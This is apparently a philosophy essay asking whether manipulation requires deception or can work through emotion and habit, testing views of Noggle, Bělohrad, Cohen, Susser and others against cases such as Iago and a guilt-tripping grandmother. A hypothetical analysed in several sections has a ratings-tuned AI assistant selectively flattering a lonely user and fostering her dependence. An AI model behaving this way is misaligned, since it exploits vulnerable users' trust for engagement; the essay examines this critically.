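# Does Manipulation Require Deception, or Can It Work Through Emotion and Habit?

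## The question and the cases that test it

Manipulation is a way of influencing what someone believes, feels or does without reasoning with them or forcing them. Guilt trips, flattery, nagging and slanted advertising are all commonly called manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first recorded English use of the word in this psychological sense to 1828, and philosophers started writing papers about its meaning only in the 1970s. They still don't agree on what it means, and much of their disagreement is about deception. Some hold that a manipulator has to deceive the target, or at least conceal something. Others think a manipulator can use true statements, or say nothing, and work on the target's feelings or train the target's habits.

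### Between persuasion and coercion

Definitions of manipulation usually start by distinguishing it from coercion and rational persuasion. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates both with two men who want money from a woman called Valerie. Cody coerces her by saying "your money or your life", a threat that leaves her no reasonable choice but to hand over the money. Rick, who works for a charity, uses rational persuasion. He offers her what he takes to be good moral reasons to help people in need and lets her weigh them.

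Much of ordinary life falls in the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes a medical example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whose 1986 book on informed consent contains one of the earliest sustained discussions of the subject. A physician makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a certain drug. The patient doubts that the drug is his best course but takes it anyway to stay on good terms with his doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

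Cohen uses a pair of examples to argue against ranking the three kinds of influence by how hard they push, with manipulation somewhere in the middle. In one, a gang member stops you in an alley and threatens to beat you unless you hand over your shoes. In the other, a rich man who likes toying with people stops you in the same alley and offers you a million dollars for them on the spot. The money may well be harder to resist than the threat, yet most of us would call the threat coercion and the offer manipulation. The type of influence also depends on the two people and how they read each other. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" can be a fair reminder of the consequences of a choice, a way of pressuring someone, or an outright threat. The border between manipulation and coercion is therefore blurry, but this matters little here because nobody in the test cases below makes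 a threat.

Manipulation is harder to distinguish from everyday influence. People smile at the clerk before they ask for something and dress up for job interviews, and Todd mentions a man who puts on cologne before a date. None of them is offering reasons or coercing anyone, but hardly anyone would call them manipulators, so "neither persuasion nor coercion" cannot be the whole definition. Todd suggests that manipulation, unlike wearing cologne, requires an excuse or a justification.

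We can start by defining manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think needs a justification. This definition deliberately leaves open what these influences have in common that would make them need justifying. Deception is one candidate. Cohen, in the same book, disputes even this definition, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad. He counts as manipulation many of the small non-rational adjustments that make social life bearable, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go ahead.

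Philosophers of free will use the word "manipulation" for something far more drastic, such as neuroscientists steering a man through a chip in his brain or a programmer rewriting most of someone's mind. Their debate is about whether anyone is free in a world where earlier causes fix every action. The ordinary manipulation of one person by another is a separate subject with its own problems.

### Four terms

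The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Because deception must be intentional under this definition, a white object that looks red under odd lighting deceives nobody, and neither does a speaker who passes on an honest mistake. Deception also has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

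Under this definition, a person can deceive without making a false statement, or any statement at all. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though for a holiday, and an unmarried person can deceive others by wearing a wedding ring. A person can also deceive by saying something true that implies something false, which philosophers call paltering. In a double bluff, Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, because he expects Trofim to conclude that Pavel is going to Minsk. So a speaker who says only true things still deceives if she uses them to plant a false belief.

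Some philosophers want a wider definition of deception. Suppose Michael has no idea what state a bridge is in, convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael had no belief about the bridge's safety, so he did not believe he was telling her something false. If this is deception, as it seems to several writers, then a deceiver does not have to believe that a claim is false, only to lack the belief that it is true.

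Whether all manipulation involves deception is a separate question from whether all deception is manipulation. Cohen denies that all deception is manipulation. In his example, a passerby asks a grumpy man whether a street leads to the market, and the man says "No clue!" because he cannot face a conversation. The man has deceived the passerby, but Cohen does not think he manipulated him, because he took no interest in the passerby's mind and had no plan that involved him.

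Affect covers feelings, emotions and moods, including Othello's jealousy, a low mood and the comfort of having someone to talk to. Influencing people through affect is not necessarily suspect. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body work on people's feelings, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, they are not obviously manipulative even when they tell the viewer nothing new. Much depends on whether the emotion is fitting, meaning that its kind and strength suit its object, as fear suits a real danger.

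A habit is a learned tendency to respond to a cue without making a fresh decision, and it can outlast the reason for it. For example, someone who moved the kitchen bin a month ago may still drop tea bags where it used to stand. One person can give another a habit through conditioning, which changes how often someone does something by rewarding or punishing it, or by pairing a cue with a feeling. Noggle (1996) points out in *Manipulative Actions* that conditioning can apparently produce a motive without changing any belief. If it creates no new belief, it can't deceive by creating a false one.

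Autonomy means governing one's life by motives one has endorsed, or could endorse, on reflection. A man who visits his sister every Sunday out of an affection he has never examined is therefore acting autonomously if he would endorse that affection on examining it. The usual objection to manipulation is that it damages autonomy, and at first sight that objection applies as easily to a guilt trip as to a lie.

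### Two questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that a theory of manipulation has to answer. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and how to tell. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong and why. Cohen builds his book around the same two questions.

Influence can be manipulative without being wrong. Suppose an interrogator gets a captured terrorist to reveal where she has hidden a bomb by heightening her fears and making her feel guilty. His conduct looks clearly manipulative, but it also looks justified, given the lives at stake. Someone who defined manipulation as wrongful influence would have to deny either that he manipulated her or that he was justified. The philosopher Allen Wood objects more generally to such definitions. He thinks that, to be useful in moral argument, the word should pick out facts about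 what someone did, so that people can then argue about whether those facts make the conduct wrong.

The two answers still constrain each other. If every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation, and manipulation is always wrong, then the smile at the clerk is wrong. That conclusion is implausible, so we must reject at least one of the two claims.

Deception matters to both questions. Noggle suspected that philosophers had written little about manipulation because they assumed that it always involves deception. If it does, manipulation is wrong for whatever reason deception is wrong, and an ethics of deception will cover it. But if some manipulation involves no deception, something else must make it wrong when it is wrong, and it is not obvious what.

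If manipulation requires deception, an AI system that says only true things, and plants no false beliefs with them, cannot manipulate anyone, however it makes people feel and however often they come back to it. Its developer could answer a charge of manipulation with transcripts showing that the system never said anything false or misleading. Those transcripts would be a much weaker defense if manipulation can happen without deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and screen layouts on a platform's users and keeps whatever holds their attention. This procedure doesn't require any false statements, but it could easily arrive at influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

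### Six cases

The following cases differ in how much false belief they involve, how openly the influencer acts, and what the influence works on.

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago wants to destroy Othello, his commander. He uses hints and a handkerchief planted in another man's room to convince Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, and he plays on Othello's jealousy and rage until Othello kills her. Noggle lists this as two cases, one about the false evidence and one about the emotions.

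You call your grandmother, and she tells you, truthfully, that she has been very lonely since her husband died. She then asks, in a pitiful and faintly accusing voice, when you are finally going to visit. You may see clearly what she is doing, but you still feel guilty and start looking for a free weekend.

In a 1978 paper that is among the first on manipulation, Joel Rudinow describes a man called Jones who hasn't spent an evening at home in two weeks and is about to leave for his weekly poker game. His wife appears in a see-through nightdress and tries to seduce him. When he accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying, she admits it at once.

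A teenager nags a parent for a new phone, day after day. The parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and what the nagging is for.

The fifth case is a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for his work on conditioning. In the story, his students agree to pay attention to him only when he steps towards the door, and before long he is lecturing from the hallway.

This story is probably folklore, and Noggle tells it with a "supposedly". *Skinner on Campus* (Futility Closet, 2011) reproduces a passage from a 1970 psychology textbook in which a class at the University of Minnesota laughed harder at an unnamed psychology professor's jokes whenever he moved to the right of the room. The fact-checking site Snopes treats the trained professor as a legend whose details vary; in one version he ends up giving whole lectures from the top of an upturned wastebasket. The story is therefore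 not evidence that students can do this to a lecturer, but like the fictional case of Iago, it can still test a definition, because a test case only needs to be possible.

The last case is hypothetical. Mara, lonely after a divorce, talks every night to an AI assistant that its developer has tuned to get higher ratings from users. Every sentence it produces is true, and she knows it is a program. After three months, she turns to it before she turns to her friends.

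The description specifies whether the sentences are true and what Mara knows about their source, but not whether everything she concludes from them is true. Pavel's remark to Trofim shows that this is a separate question.

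## The view that manipulation must deceive or conceal

Philosophers who tie manipulation to deception or concealment disagree about what it requires. On the strictest view, the manipulator must give her target a false belief. Others think it is enough that she hides her aim, or that the target doesn't notice the influence. The guilt-tripping grandmother, the nagging teenager and Jones's wife are a problem for all of these views, because the targets in these cases can see what is going on.

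### False beliefs

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics* that manipulation is inherently deceptive. His test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether the interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the person subject to it, which is roughly what we would take her to want. But he found only a few of the cases he catalogued ethically worrying, according to *Summer Reading*, a City Ethics post about the book.

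The reasoning behind the strict view goes roughly like this:

1. A manipulator gets someone to act against her own will without forcing her.
2. People act against their own will only if someone forces them or they misunderstand their situation.
3. So a manipulator has to make the target misunderstand her situation, which means deceiving her.

Iago's manipulation of Othello fits this view well. Othello loves Desdemona and would not have killed her if he had known the truth, so Iago needed a false belief to turn him against her. Critics of advertising often reason the same way. They object to the Marlboro man because he links vitality with a product that causes lung cancer.

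The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon also condemns manipulation as a way of giving people false beliefs and expectations. Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M* reproduces in full the rule he calls Principle M. Suppose a farmer wants help with his harvest from a neighbor who is free to refuse. He lets her expect that he will help with hers in return, and she would refuse without that expectation. But he has no intention of helping her, and he can foresee that she will lose a good part of her crop. Principle M forbids this unless he has some special justification. But the rule covers only when one kind of manipulation is wrong, and it doesn't follow that all manipulation takes this form. The grandmother, for example, offers nothing in return for a visit.

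She also tells the truth about being lonely. A defender of the strict view could answer that your guilt contains the false belief that you have neglected her. But she may well believe this too. If so, she isn't deceiving you even if she is wrong, because a deceiver has to think the belief she plants is false. You might also feel guilty while believing that you have done nothing wrong. Noggle avoids this problem by counting faulty emotions alongside false beliefs, but then manipulation no longer requires deception. The other two cases are even harder for the strict view. The parent has no false belief about the phone or the teenager, and Jones knows what his wife is doing because she has told him.

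People sometimes knowingly do what they judge to be worse, which philosophers call akrasia. If Jones stays home while thinking that he ought to have gone to his game, we can explain this without assuming he has a false belief. So it is a mistake to claim that people act against their own will only when someone forces them or they misunderstand their situation.

### Hidden intentions

A manipulator can say only true things about the world and still mislead people about herself. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that this is what all manipulators do: they project an intention that they don't really have. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

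1. All manipulation involves a lack of openness about the manipulator's true intentions.
2. This lack of openness gives the target false beliefs about the manipulator's state of mind, and so it is deception.
3. So all manipulation is deception.

The best reason to accept this view is that it explains how true statements can manipulate. A man might recommend a car to a friend, get every fact about it right, and not mention that the dealer is paying him. She knows he is trying to influence her but not why, so she has no particular reason to ask which facts he left out. People examine advice more closely when the adviser stands to gain, and by hiding his motive he avoids that scrutiny.

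Bělohrad models manipulation on lying. Someone whose hidden aim is discovered has still manipulated, just as a liar whom nobody believes has still lied. So he can count your grandmother's guilt trip as manipulation even when you see through it, provided she meant to hide what she was doing. He also insists that we need good evidence of an ulterior motive before calling anyone a manipulator.

A teenager who nags you to buy something has no ulterior motive. Bělohrad responds to cases like this by asking whether the manipulator could be explicit about her intentions, rather than whether the target can see through her. This response is somewhat convincing for guilt trips. If your grandmother said "I am using this voice to make you feel guilty", she would probably spoil the effect. But a teenager can announce "I'm going to ask you every day until you buy it", and the nagging will work at least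 as well.

The test also counts too much as manipulation. A man who told his date "I'm wearing this cologne so that you'll like me" would spoil the cologne's effect, but hardly anyone thinks he is a manipulator for keeping quiet. An influence can work better unannounced without deceiving anyone.

Cohen instead replies that announcing a guilt trip isn't the same as performing one, and that the performance can work on someone who knows exactly what it is for. He also mentions open-label placebos, which seem to help even though doctors tell patients that the pills are placebos. This example is weaker because few people would call an honest prescription manipulative, though it does show that a fully disclosed influence can work without being rational persuasion.

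Bělohrad's other answer is that open influence of this kind is really coercion. In Rudinow's story, he notes, the wife is certain that Jones won't be able to resist her, and this is why she can afford to be frank. Cohen thinks that this has absurd consequences:

- An unfaithful husband could escape all blame in an alimony suit by showing that his lover had seduced him openly.
- Sex that followed an open seduction would count as rape.
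- Drug companies' attractive sales representatives would be coercing doctors, who know just why the representatives are being so attentive to them.

He also extends Rudinow's story. Suppose Jones realizes that he can get his wife to seduce him by pretending that he wants to go out. She sees through this and plays along anyway. If open seduction is coercion, they are now coercing each other in a game both entered voluntarily.

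Cohen's best point is the more general one that knowing about an influence normally gives a person more control over it. So if seduction coerces Jones when he knows about it, it should coerce him even more when he doesn't. Hidden seduction then wouldn't be manipulation either, and Bělohrad would lose some of the cases that his theory handles best.

In a note, Bělohrad grants that one of his cases may be neither coercion nor manipulation, though he doubts that there is a fitting name for it. English already calls what the wife and the teenager do "manipulation". Refusing to call it that saves the theory by redefining its subject. This could be worth doing because it would give us a simple explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Bělohrad holds that all manipulation is prima facie immoral because all of it contains deception. But the redefinition doesn't help us decide whether there is anything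 wrong with guilt trips and nagging.

Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, rejects Goodin's definition because he thinks it conflicts with our considered judgments. His own definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions. So a manipulator doesn't have to fool anyone as long as she could plausibly deny what she was doing. This fits the grandmother, who can say she was only telling you how she felt, but not the teenager, who has nothing left to deny, or Jones's wife, who has confessed.

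Cohen also disputes the claim that hiding one's intentions amounts to deception. A shopper who doesn't tell the shopkeeper why she wants a rope has left him ignorant, but she hasn't deceived him. Withholding information can be deceptive when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Cohen argues that we have no default duty to disclose our intentions, because such a duty would destroy our privacy.

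His example is Isaac, who feels worthless because a stroke has left him slightly disabled. His neighbor Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one from her favorite store when she remembers that Isaac was proud of his carpentry and is fond of her, so she asks him to make it instead. Isaac thinks she came for help, but her real aim is to help him. Cohen concludes that she manipulated him without deceiving him, since everything she told him was true.

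This case is less convincing than the open seduction. Cohen accepts that Nicole intentionally gave Isaac a false belief about her aim, which is enough for deception on the traditional definition. Someone who holds that definition can say that Nicole deceived Isaac for his own good.

### Hidden influence

The loosest version of this view doesn't require a false belief. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as covert influence, meaning that the target lacks knowledge or understanding of how it affects her. The best-known version, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019), defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decision-making by targeting and exploiting its vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting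 her decision.

On this definition, deception is only one kind of manipulation. A man who wants his partner to clean the house can lie that his mother is coming to visit. He could also exploit his partner's guilt or desires without creating any false belief, and this would still be manipulation as long as the partner didn't notice the strategy.

Their main argument can be put in four steps:

1. When someone knows about an influence on her, she takes it into account in deciding what to do.
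2. A decision that takes the influence into account is still her own.
3. Manipulation makes a decision less her own.
4. So manipulation has to work through influences that she doesn't know about.

This view gives the clearest account of how concealment damages critical reflection. To reflect on a motive, you have to know that you have it and have some idea where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", though the two figures mean the same thing. A patient who is unaware of this effect can think hard about the operation and still not correct for it. She will probably attribute her decision to the good odds. As Susser and his coauthors explain it, people in her position act for reasons they can't recognize and feel played when they find out later.

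The view also covers cases where neither the facts nor the motive is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum imagine a psychiatrist's advertisements that appear only to people suspected of having depression, and only at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. The advertisements can be entirely true, and everyone knows that advertisers want customers, but the readers don't know why they are seeing this one now.

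The open cases are still a problem, and Susser and his coauthors address them directly. They suspect that when people speak of overt guilt-tripping or seduction as manipulation, they are usually looking at an attempt at covert influence that failed to stay hidden. We may call such a person manipulative because she keeps trying to manipulate people. Strictly speaking, though, she succeeds only when her target is unaware of what she is doing. (Bělohrad would disagree, since for him the attempt is already manipulation.)

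This reply doesn't fit Jones's wife or the teenager, since neither of them tried to hide anything. It fits the grandmother better, but it implies that she tried to manipulate you and failed, which is odd because her guilt trip worked.

The trouble is that people can only sometimes take an influence into account once they know about it. A shopper who realizes that a website's countdown clock is there to rush her can ignore it. But feelings don't always go away when we notice where they came from. In one of Cohen's examples, a mother asks how her daughter can do this to her "after all the hardship I went through in raising you", when "this" is some trifling matter that is none of the mother's business. The daughter sees through it at once but reluctantly admits that it works on her anyway.

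The daughter knew what was happening when she gave in, but that alone doesn't show that the choice was her own. A mugging victim also knows what is happening when he hands over his wallet. Susser and his coauthors accept that coercion is usually wrong even though it is open, so they can't assume that an open influence doesn't interfere with a person's choice. A defender could say that the daughter's choice was still hers because she made it knowingly. This has some merit, and many people in her position would blame themselves.

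A defender of any of these views could also say that manipulation always conceals something. You know that your grandmother is using guilt to get you to visit, but perhaps you don't know how strongly the guilt is affecting you, or why that tone of voice affects you more than another. This is probably true, but it is also true of arguments, since nobody knows exactly why one argument convinced them and another equally good one didn't. If this much ignorance made an influence covert, most persuasion by argument would be covert too, and concealment would no longer distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion.

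### False beliefs without deception?

So far we have used the traditional definition of deception. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that this definition is too broad. He points out that if someone gave you a false belief by stimulating your brain, we wouldn't say they had deceived you. Cohen thinks that deceiving people means convincing them of a falsehood, and that this isn't the only way to cause a false belief.

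He gives these examples, among others:

- A drug company knows that people associate blue with tranquility, so it makes its tranquilizers blue. Customers come to believe, falsely, that they are stronger than a rival's identical orange pills.
- A homeowner makes her house smell of fresh pine before buyers visit, and they overestimate what it is worth.
- One shop posts a notice that paying by credit card costs 3% extra. The shop next door has the same prices but advertises a discount for cash, and most people conclude that it is cheaper.
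- Someone discloses the whole truth in such detail that the listener gets confused and ends up believing something false.

Cohen says that all of these people manipulate without deceiving. On his account, deception feeds false information to a person's judgment but leaves the judgment working normally. These manipulators provide no false information and make the judgment itself work badly. Cohen thinks actions can convey false information, as statements can. The householder who packs a bag to fool a thief deceives him, because packing conveys "I am about to go on a journey". A blue pill, he argues, doesn't convey anything that could be true or false.

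Manipulation that uses a false statement may still not involve deception. Suppose A tells B something false that B finds too implausible to believe. B then reasons that saying it would be a foolish risk if it weren't true, and that A isn't the type to take such risks, so he comes to believe it. If A planned all of this, Cohen counts it as manipulation without deception, because B's own misjudgment of A's character convinced him.

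Cohen thinks the distinction matters morally because we have a duty not to tell people falsehoods, but at most a much weaker duty to make sure they reason well about what we tell them.

Vladimir Krstić replied to this line of argument in 2024. He takes its strongest version to claim that someone who compromises the victim's reasoning manipulates without deceiving, while someone who gives the victim misleading evidence that justifies the false belief deceives without manipulating. Krstić rejects Cohen's argument. He thinks the traditional definition of deception fits our most basic intuitions and that the argument gives us no good reason to abandon it.

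A strict either/or between manipulation and deception looks wrong. Iago gives Othello misleading evidence and also makes him too jealous to judge it properly. In his later paper, Cohen says that manipulation and deception partly overlap. He gives the double bluff as a clear example of both, since Pavel has to work out how Trofim will interpret him.

Accepting that many acts are both manipulative and deceptive doesn't settle what to say about the blue pills, however, because one could still think, with Cohen, that a deceiver has to convey something false. Common usage seems to support Cohen on the two shops, since it would be odd to accuse one shopkeeper of deception for truthfully describing the same prices as his neighbor. It supports him less well on the implausible lie. If A tells B something false to make him believe it, and B ends up believing it, most people would say that A deceived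 B, even if in a roundabout way.

This dispute makes little difference to whether manipulation requires deception. If Krstić is right, the drug company is deceiving its customers, and its case is no longer a counterexample to the strict view. But the guilt trip, the nagging and the open seduction don't depend on false beliefs, so they remain counterexamples on either definition. The dispute matters more to a developer who offers transcripts as proof that its system never deceived anyone. On the traditional definition, the developer could have deceived users through the order, tone or framing of true sentences, and a reader who only checked each sentence for truth would miss it.

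### What would be hidden from Mara

On the strict view, Mara's conversations with her AI assistant involve manipulation only if she has a false belief that someone meant her to have. One candidate is the belief that the assistant cares about her, though this raises problems of its own. A less dramatic candidate might arise when she describes a quarrel with a friend. If the assistant mentions only the true things that put her in a good light, she may wrongly conclude that she did nothing to cause the quarrel. But the developer has never heard of the quarrel, so it is hard to see how the developer could have intended her to believe this while taking it to be false.

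A different definition of deception would make this easier. In *A functional analysis of human deception*, Krstić argues that a person's behavior is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whether or not she intends to mislead anyone. If this account of human deception also applied to software, we would have to ask what function the assistant's flattering selection of truths serves. That function might be to earn high ratings, which is not the same as misleading Mara, though misleading her might be how the assistant earns them.

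On the hidden-intention view, manipulation depends on whether Mara knows what the developer is after. She can know that the assistant is a program without knowing that the developer tuned it to get higher ratings. If the developer advertises it as a companion designed for her well-being, the intention the developer projects differs from the one it acts on, and Bělohrad could call this manipulation. If the developer says nothing either way, by Cohen's standard it has deceived her only if she had a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to rely on. A user might reasonably expect more openness from something sold as a mental health service than from a general-purpose chatbot.

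The hidden-influence view offers the strongest grounds for calling the assistant's influence on Mara manipulation. She may know about the ratings in general and still not notice how they have shaped the replies she gets, such as how quickly the assistant takes her side or how rarely it says anything she would rather not hear. Regular use may make this harder to notice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point out that once people get used to a technology, they stop paying attention to it and attend only to what it gives them. After three months of nightly conversations, Mara is probably thinking about her day and not about how the assistant responds to it. To call this manipulation under their definition, we would also have to show that she couldn't easily notice the influence if she tried, and that someone intended to influence her by exploiting a vulnerability such as her loneliness.

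A short notice on the sign-up page wouldn't rule out manipulation. Susser and his coauthors think that telling people they are being manipulated doesn't neutralize it, because they also need to understand who is doing it, how and why. But suppose the developer explained all of this to Mara, with examples from her own conversations, and corrected any false conclusions she had drawn. She understands the explanation, and the next night she still turns to the assistant before turning to her friends. These views would then give us no reason to say that the assistant is manipulating her. Anyone who thinks it still might be has to look at how it makes her feel, or at the habit she has formed.

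## Manipulation through emotion

Some philosophers think a person can be manipulated entirely through her feelings, even when she believes nothing false and can see what the manipulator is doing. Some of them think the manipulator does this by making her feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, while others think it is enough to make an option more attractive or to make refusing unpleasant. The view we accept affects whether a guilt trip counts as manipulation, and whether comforting someone ever does.

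### Emotions that don't fit

In Noggle's 1996 theory, beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong in different ways. A person's beliefs should be true, and the ones she attends to should be relevant to her situation. Her desires should match her own view of what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the circumstances and draw her attention to what matters in them. Noggle thinks you act manipulatively when you try to move someone away from one of these ideals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this with other views under the name "Trickery Account". On these views, deception is the special case of manipulation in which the faulty state is a belief.

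In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. It makes sense for Peter to be sad. But Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. Peter can be right about all the facts, including that Mary had no choice, and still end up with the wrong emotion.

As with guilt, one could object that the anger contains the false belief that Mary has done wrong. But emotions can conflict with beliefs, as when passengers who know that flying is safe are terrified at takeoff.

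The objection doesn't apply to another of Noggle's examples. Jill is worried that her employer may soon lay off many people. She and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and he reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Jill's fear suits the danger, and everything she believes about her job may be true. The problem is that the fear now affects a decision it has nothing to do with. Noggle borrows the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions direct our attention, as fear makes us attend to an approaching tornado. Jack uses this effect to draw Jill's attention to something irrelevant to the decision.

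Sulking can work in a similar way. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight is Gretel's turn. She already knows Hansel wants Chinese food, so he tells her nothing new by sulking. He is trying to use her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should under their agreement.

Your grandmother's guilt trip could be manipulative even though she says only true things, because her tone of voice can make you feel more guilt than the facts warrant. Suppose you visited her last month and have worked every weekend since. You know that she is lonely and that you could probably find a free day. These facts warrant sympathy and perhaps some regret, but not strong guilt, because you haven't neglected her.

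In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill gives two cases that support this explanation. In the first, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, and her father would rather she saved the money. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should return it. She feels guilty and returns it. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation, although in both cases the father gets what he wants by making Janice feel guilty all weekend. The obvious difference is that Janice ought to feel guilty about embezzling but not about taking a trip.

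A defender of the hidden-intention view could also point out that the first father, unlike the second, talks about fear when his real concern is money. But Janice may know this and still feel guilty enough to cancel.

Trickery accounts also explain well why many emotional appeals are innocent. If someone describes starving children in vivid detail because he thinks you aren't as sad about them as you should be, Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation. The same technique would be manipulative if the speaker thought it would make you sadder than the facts warranted. This gives trickery accounts an advantage over theories that condemn particular techniques, since almost any way of moving people emotionally has both honest and dishonest uses.

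Barnhill thinks that Noggle is nearly right but that his account covers too much. She imagines two conversations with a fictional version of President George W. Bush, who is unsure about some harsh security policies. In one, his vice president flatters his image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions. In the other, an adviser tells him that tough-looking decisions will help him get re-elected. The president approves the policies both times. He may fall short of an ideal in the second conversation by being too self-interested, but Barnhill doesn't think the adviser manipulates him, because the adviser only points out where his interests lie.

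So she adds the condition that the target must fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against the target's own interests, or is likely to be in the circumstances. The word "typically" leaves room for manipulation that helps people. In another of her cases, a nurse flirts with a stubborn heart patient to get him to take his medicine. Taking it is good for him, but doing things because someone flirts with you is usually not in your interest, so the nurse can still be manipulating him.

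### Whose standard of fittingness?

If manipulation depends on whether an emotion is fitting, we need to know whose view counts. Your grandmother might think any decent grandchild would feel terrible, while you think she is exaggerating.

Noggle judges what is fitting by the influencer's own standard. One reason is that lying works the same way, since a liar says what she believes to be false, whether or not it is. He also thinks that a prohibition on manipulation would make little sense if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it. The influencer knows what she considers fitting, but she may not know what the target thinks or what is objectively right.

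It follows that if your grandmother sincerely thinks you should feel this guilty, she isn't manipulating you. Noggle accepts a similar conclusion about children who sulk because they really believe they deserve more attention. He thinks they may be selfish but doesn't think they are acting manipulatively.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that this standard fails in more serious cases. In one, a racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student to frighten her, because he sincerely thinks people from her group should feel afraid. This isn't manipulation on Noggle's standard. Werner also imagines a man, Egon, who thinks other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal whenever they serve his interests. On the same standard, Egon could deceive people and play on their emotions all his life without manipulating anyone, as long as he always did it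 for his own benefit.

These cases are a serious problem for the influencer's standard. Most of us think self-centered people are more likely to be manipulative, but on this standard, the more self-centered someone's idea of what is good for others, the less of his behavior counts as manipulation.

Werner also thinks that the standard counts some innocent acts as manipulation. Suppose the principal, out of professional habit, once treats the student with respect and helps her learn. By his own standards, he is leading her away from her ideal condition. This example is weaker than the Egon example, because Noggle requires an intention to lead the target astray. The principal may know that he is violating his own ideals without intending to lead the student astray.

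The philosopher Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which depends on whether the emotion really is faulty. This gives the right answer about Egon and the principal, but Werner raises two problems. First, two people might reflect carefully, agree about how one of them ought to feel, and both be wrong. On Hanna's standard, the other would then be manipulating her just by helping her feel that way. Second, in some situations there may be no objective fact about which emotion is appropriate.

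The second problem is less serious than it first appears, because an objective standard can be vague and still settle clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how much guilt a missed visit deserves, but we can see that the embezzler should feel guiltier than the tourist. The first problem is harder, because it seems unfair to call someone a manipulator for an honest mistake that the other person shared.

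Using the target's own standard wouldn't help much either. Someone irrationally prone to guilt may agree that she deserves to feel awful, and then, as Werner notes, we couldn't accuse anyone of manipulation for exploiting her guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion in a democracy rule out appealing to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. This would be too strict as a general test, because a doctor who isn't afraid of a patient's tumor can still think that the patient should be.

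In 2018 Noggle suggested using different standards for different purposes. To judge whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, we should look at what she thought was fitting. To decide whether to allow a practice, we may do better to ask what is objectively fitting. Werner objects that this gives us two concepts of manipulation without explaining how they are connected. That is a fair complaint about the theory, but the suggestion is still useful in practice. A hospital deciding whether nurses may flirt with patients to get them to take their medicine needs to know how this affects patients, and it can find that out without asking what each nurse thinks is fitting.

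### Making an option attractive

Trickery accounts have difficulty explaining manipulation by charm. If Jones skips his poker game because his wife has made an evening at home very appealing, it isn't clear that his attraction to her is unfitting. Noggle could say that Jones's desire to stay home is faulty because it conflicts with his own judgment that he ought to go to the game, but perhaps Jones has no such judgment and just likes poker.

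Fischer and Illies (2018), in *Modulated feelings*, don't require anything faulty. They call their theory the Pleasurable-Ends Model, and it has three conditions:

1. The manipulator makes someone do, desire or believe what the manipulator wants.
2. The manipulator does this without using or threatening force, so the target could have acted otherwise.
3. The manipulator actively changes the emotional attraction of some end, so that the target is emotionally more or less inclined to act on it than before.

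An end here is anything a person might aim for, such as eating chocolate or staying home. The first condition makes manipulation a form of power over someone, the second distinguishes it from coercion, and the third distinguishes it from argument and bargaining. Following Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, Fischer and Illies think that people pursue ends because they are good in themselves, useful or pleasant. If I want you to protect primates, I can give you reasons to think that they have rights. If I want you to buy my car, I can lower the price. If I want children to eat their porridge, I can put sugar in it. Fischer and Illies propose calling only this last kind of influence manipulation.

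Their claims about the second condition are in tension. They write that strong erotic attraction might be irresistible even when the target knows what is going on, but also that he is always ultimately free to resist. If Jones literally couldn't leave the house, he couldn't have acted otherwise, and they would have to call the seduction coercion, as Bělohrad does. By "irresistible" they probably mean very hard to resist.

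On this model, manipulation doesn't require deception. Sugar makes porridge taste better even if the children watched someone put it in. Fischer and Illies think deception can still help, mainly by hiding where an attraction came from, because people may become more critical when they realize someone added it on purpose. But deception can just as easily help someone win an argument or make a sale, so they don't think it is a special feature of manipulation.

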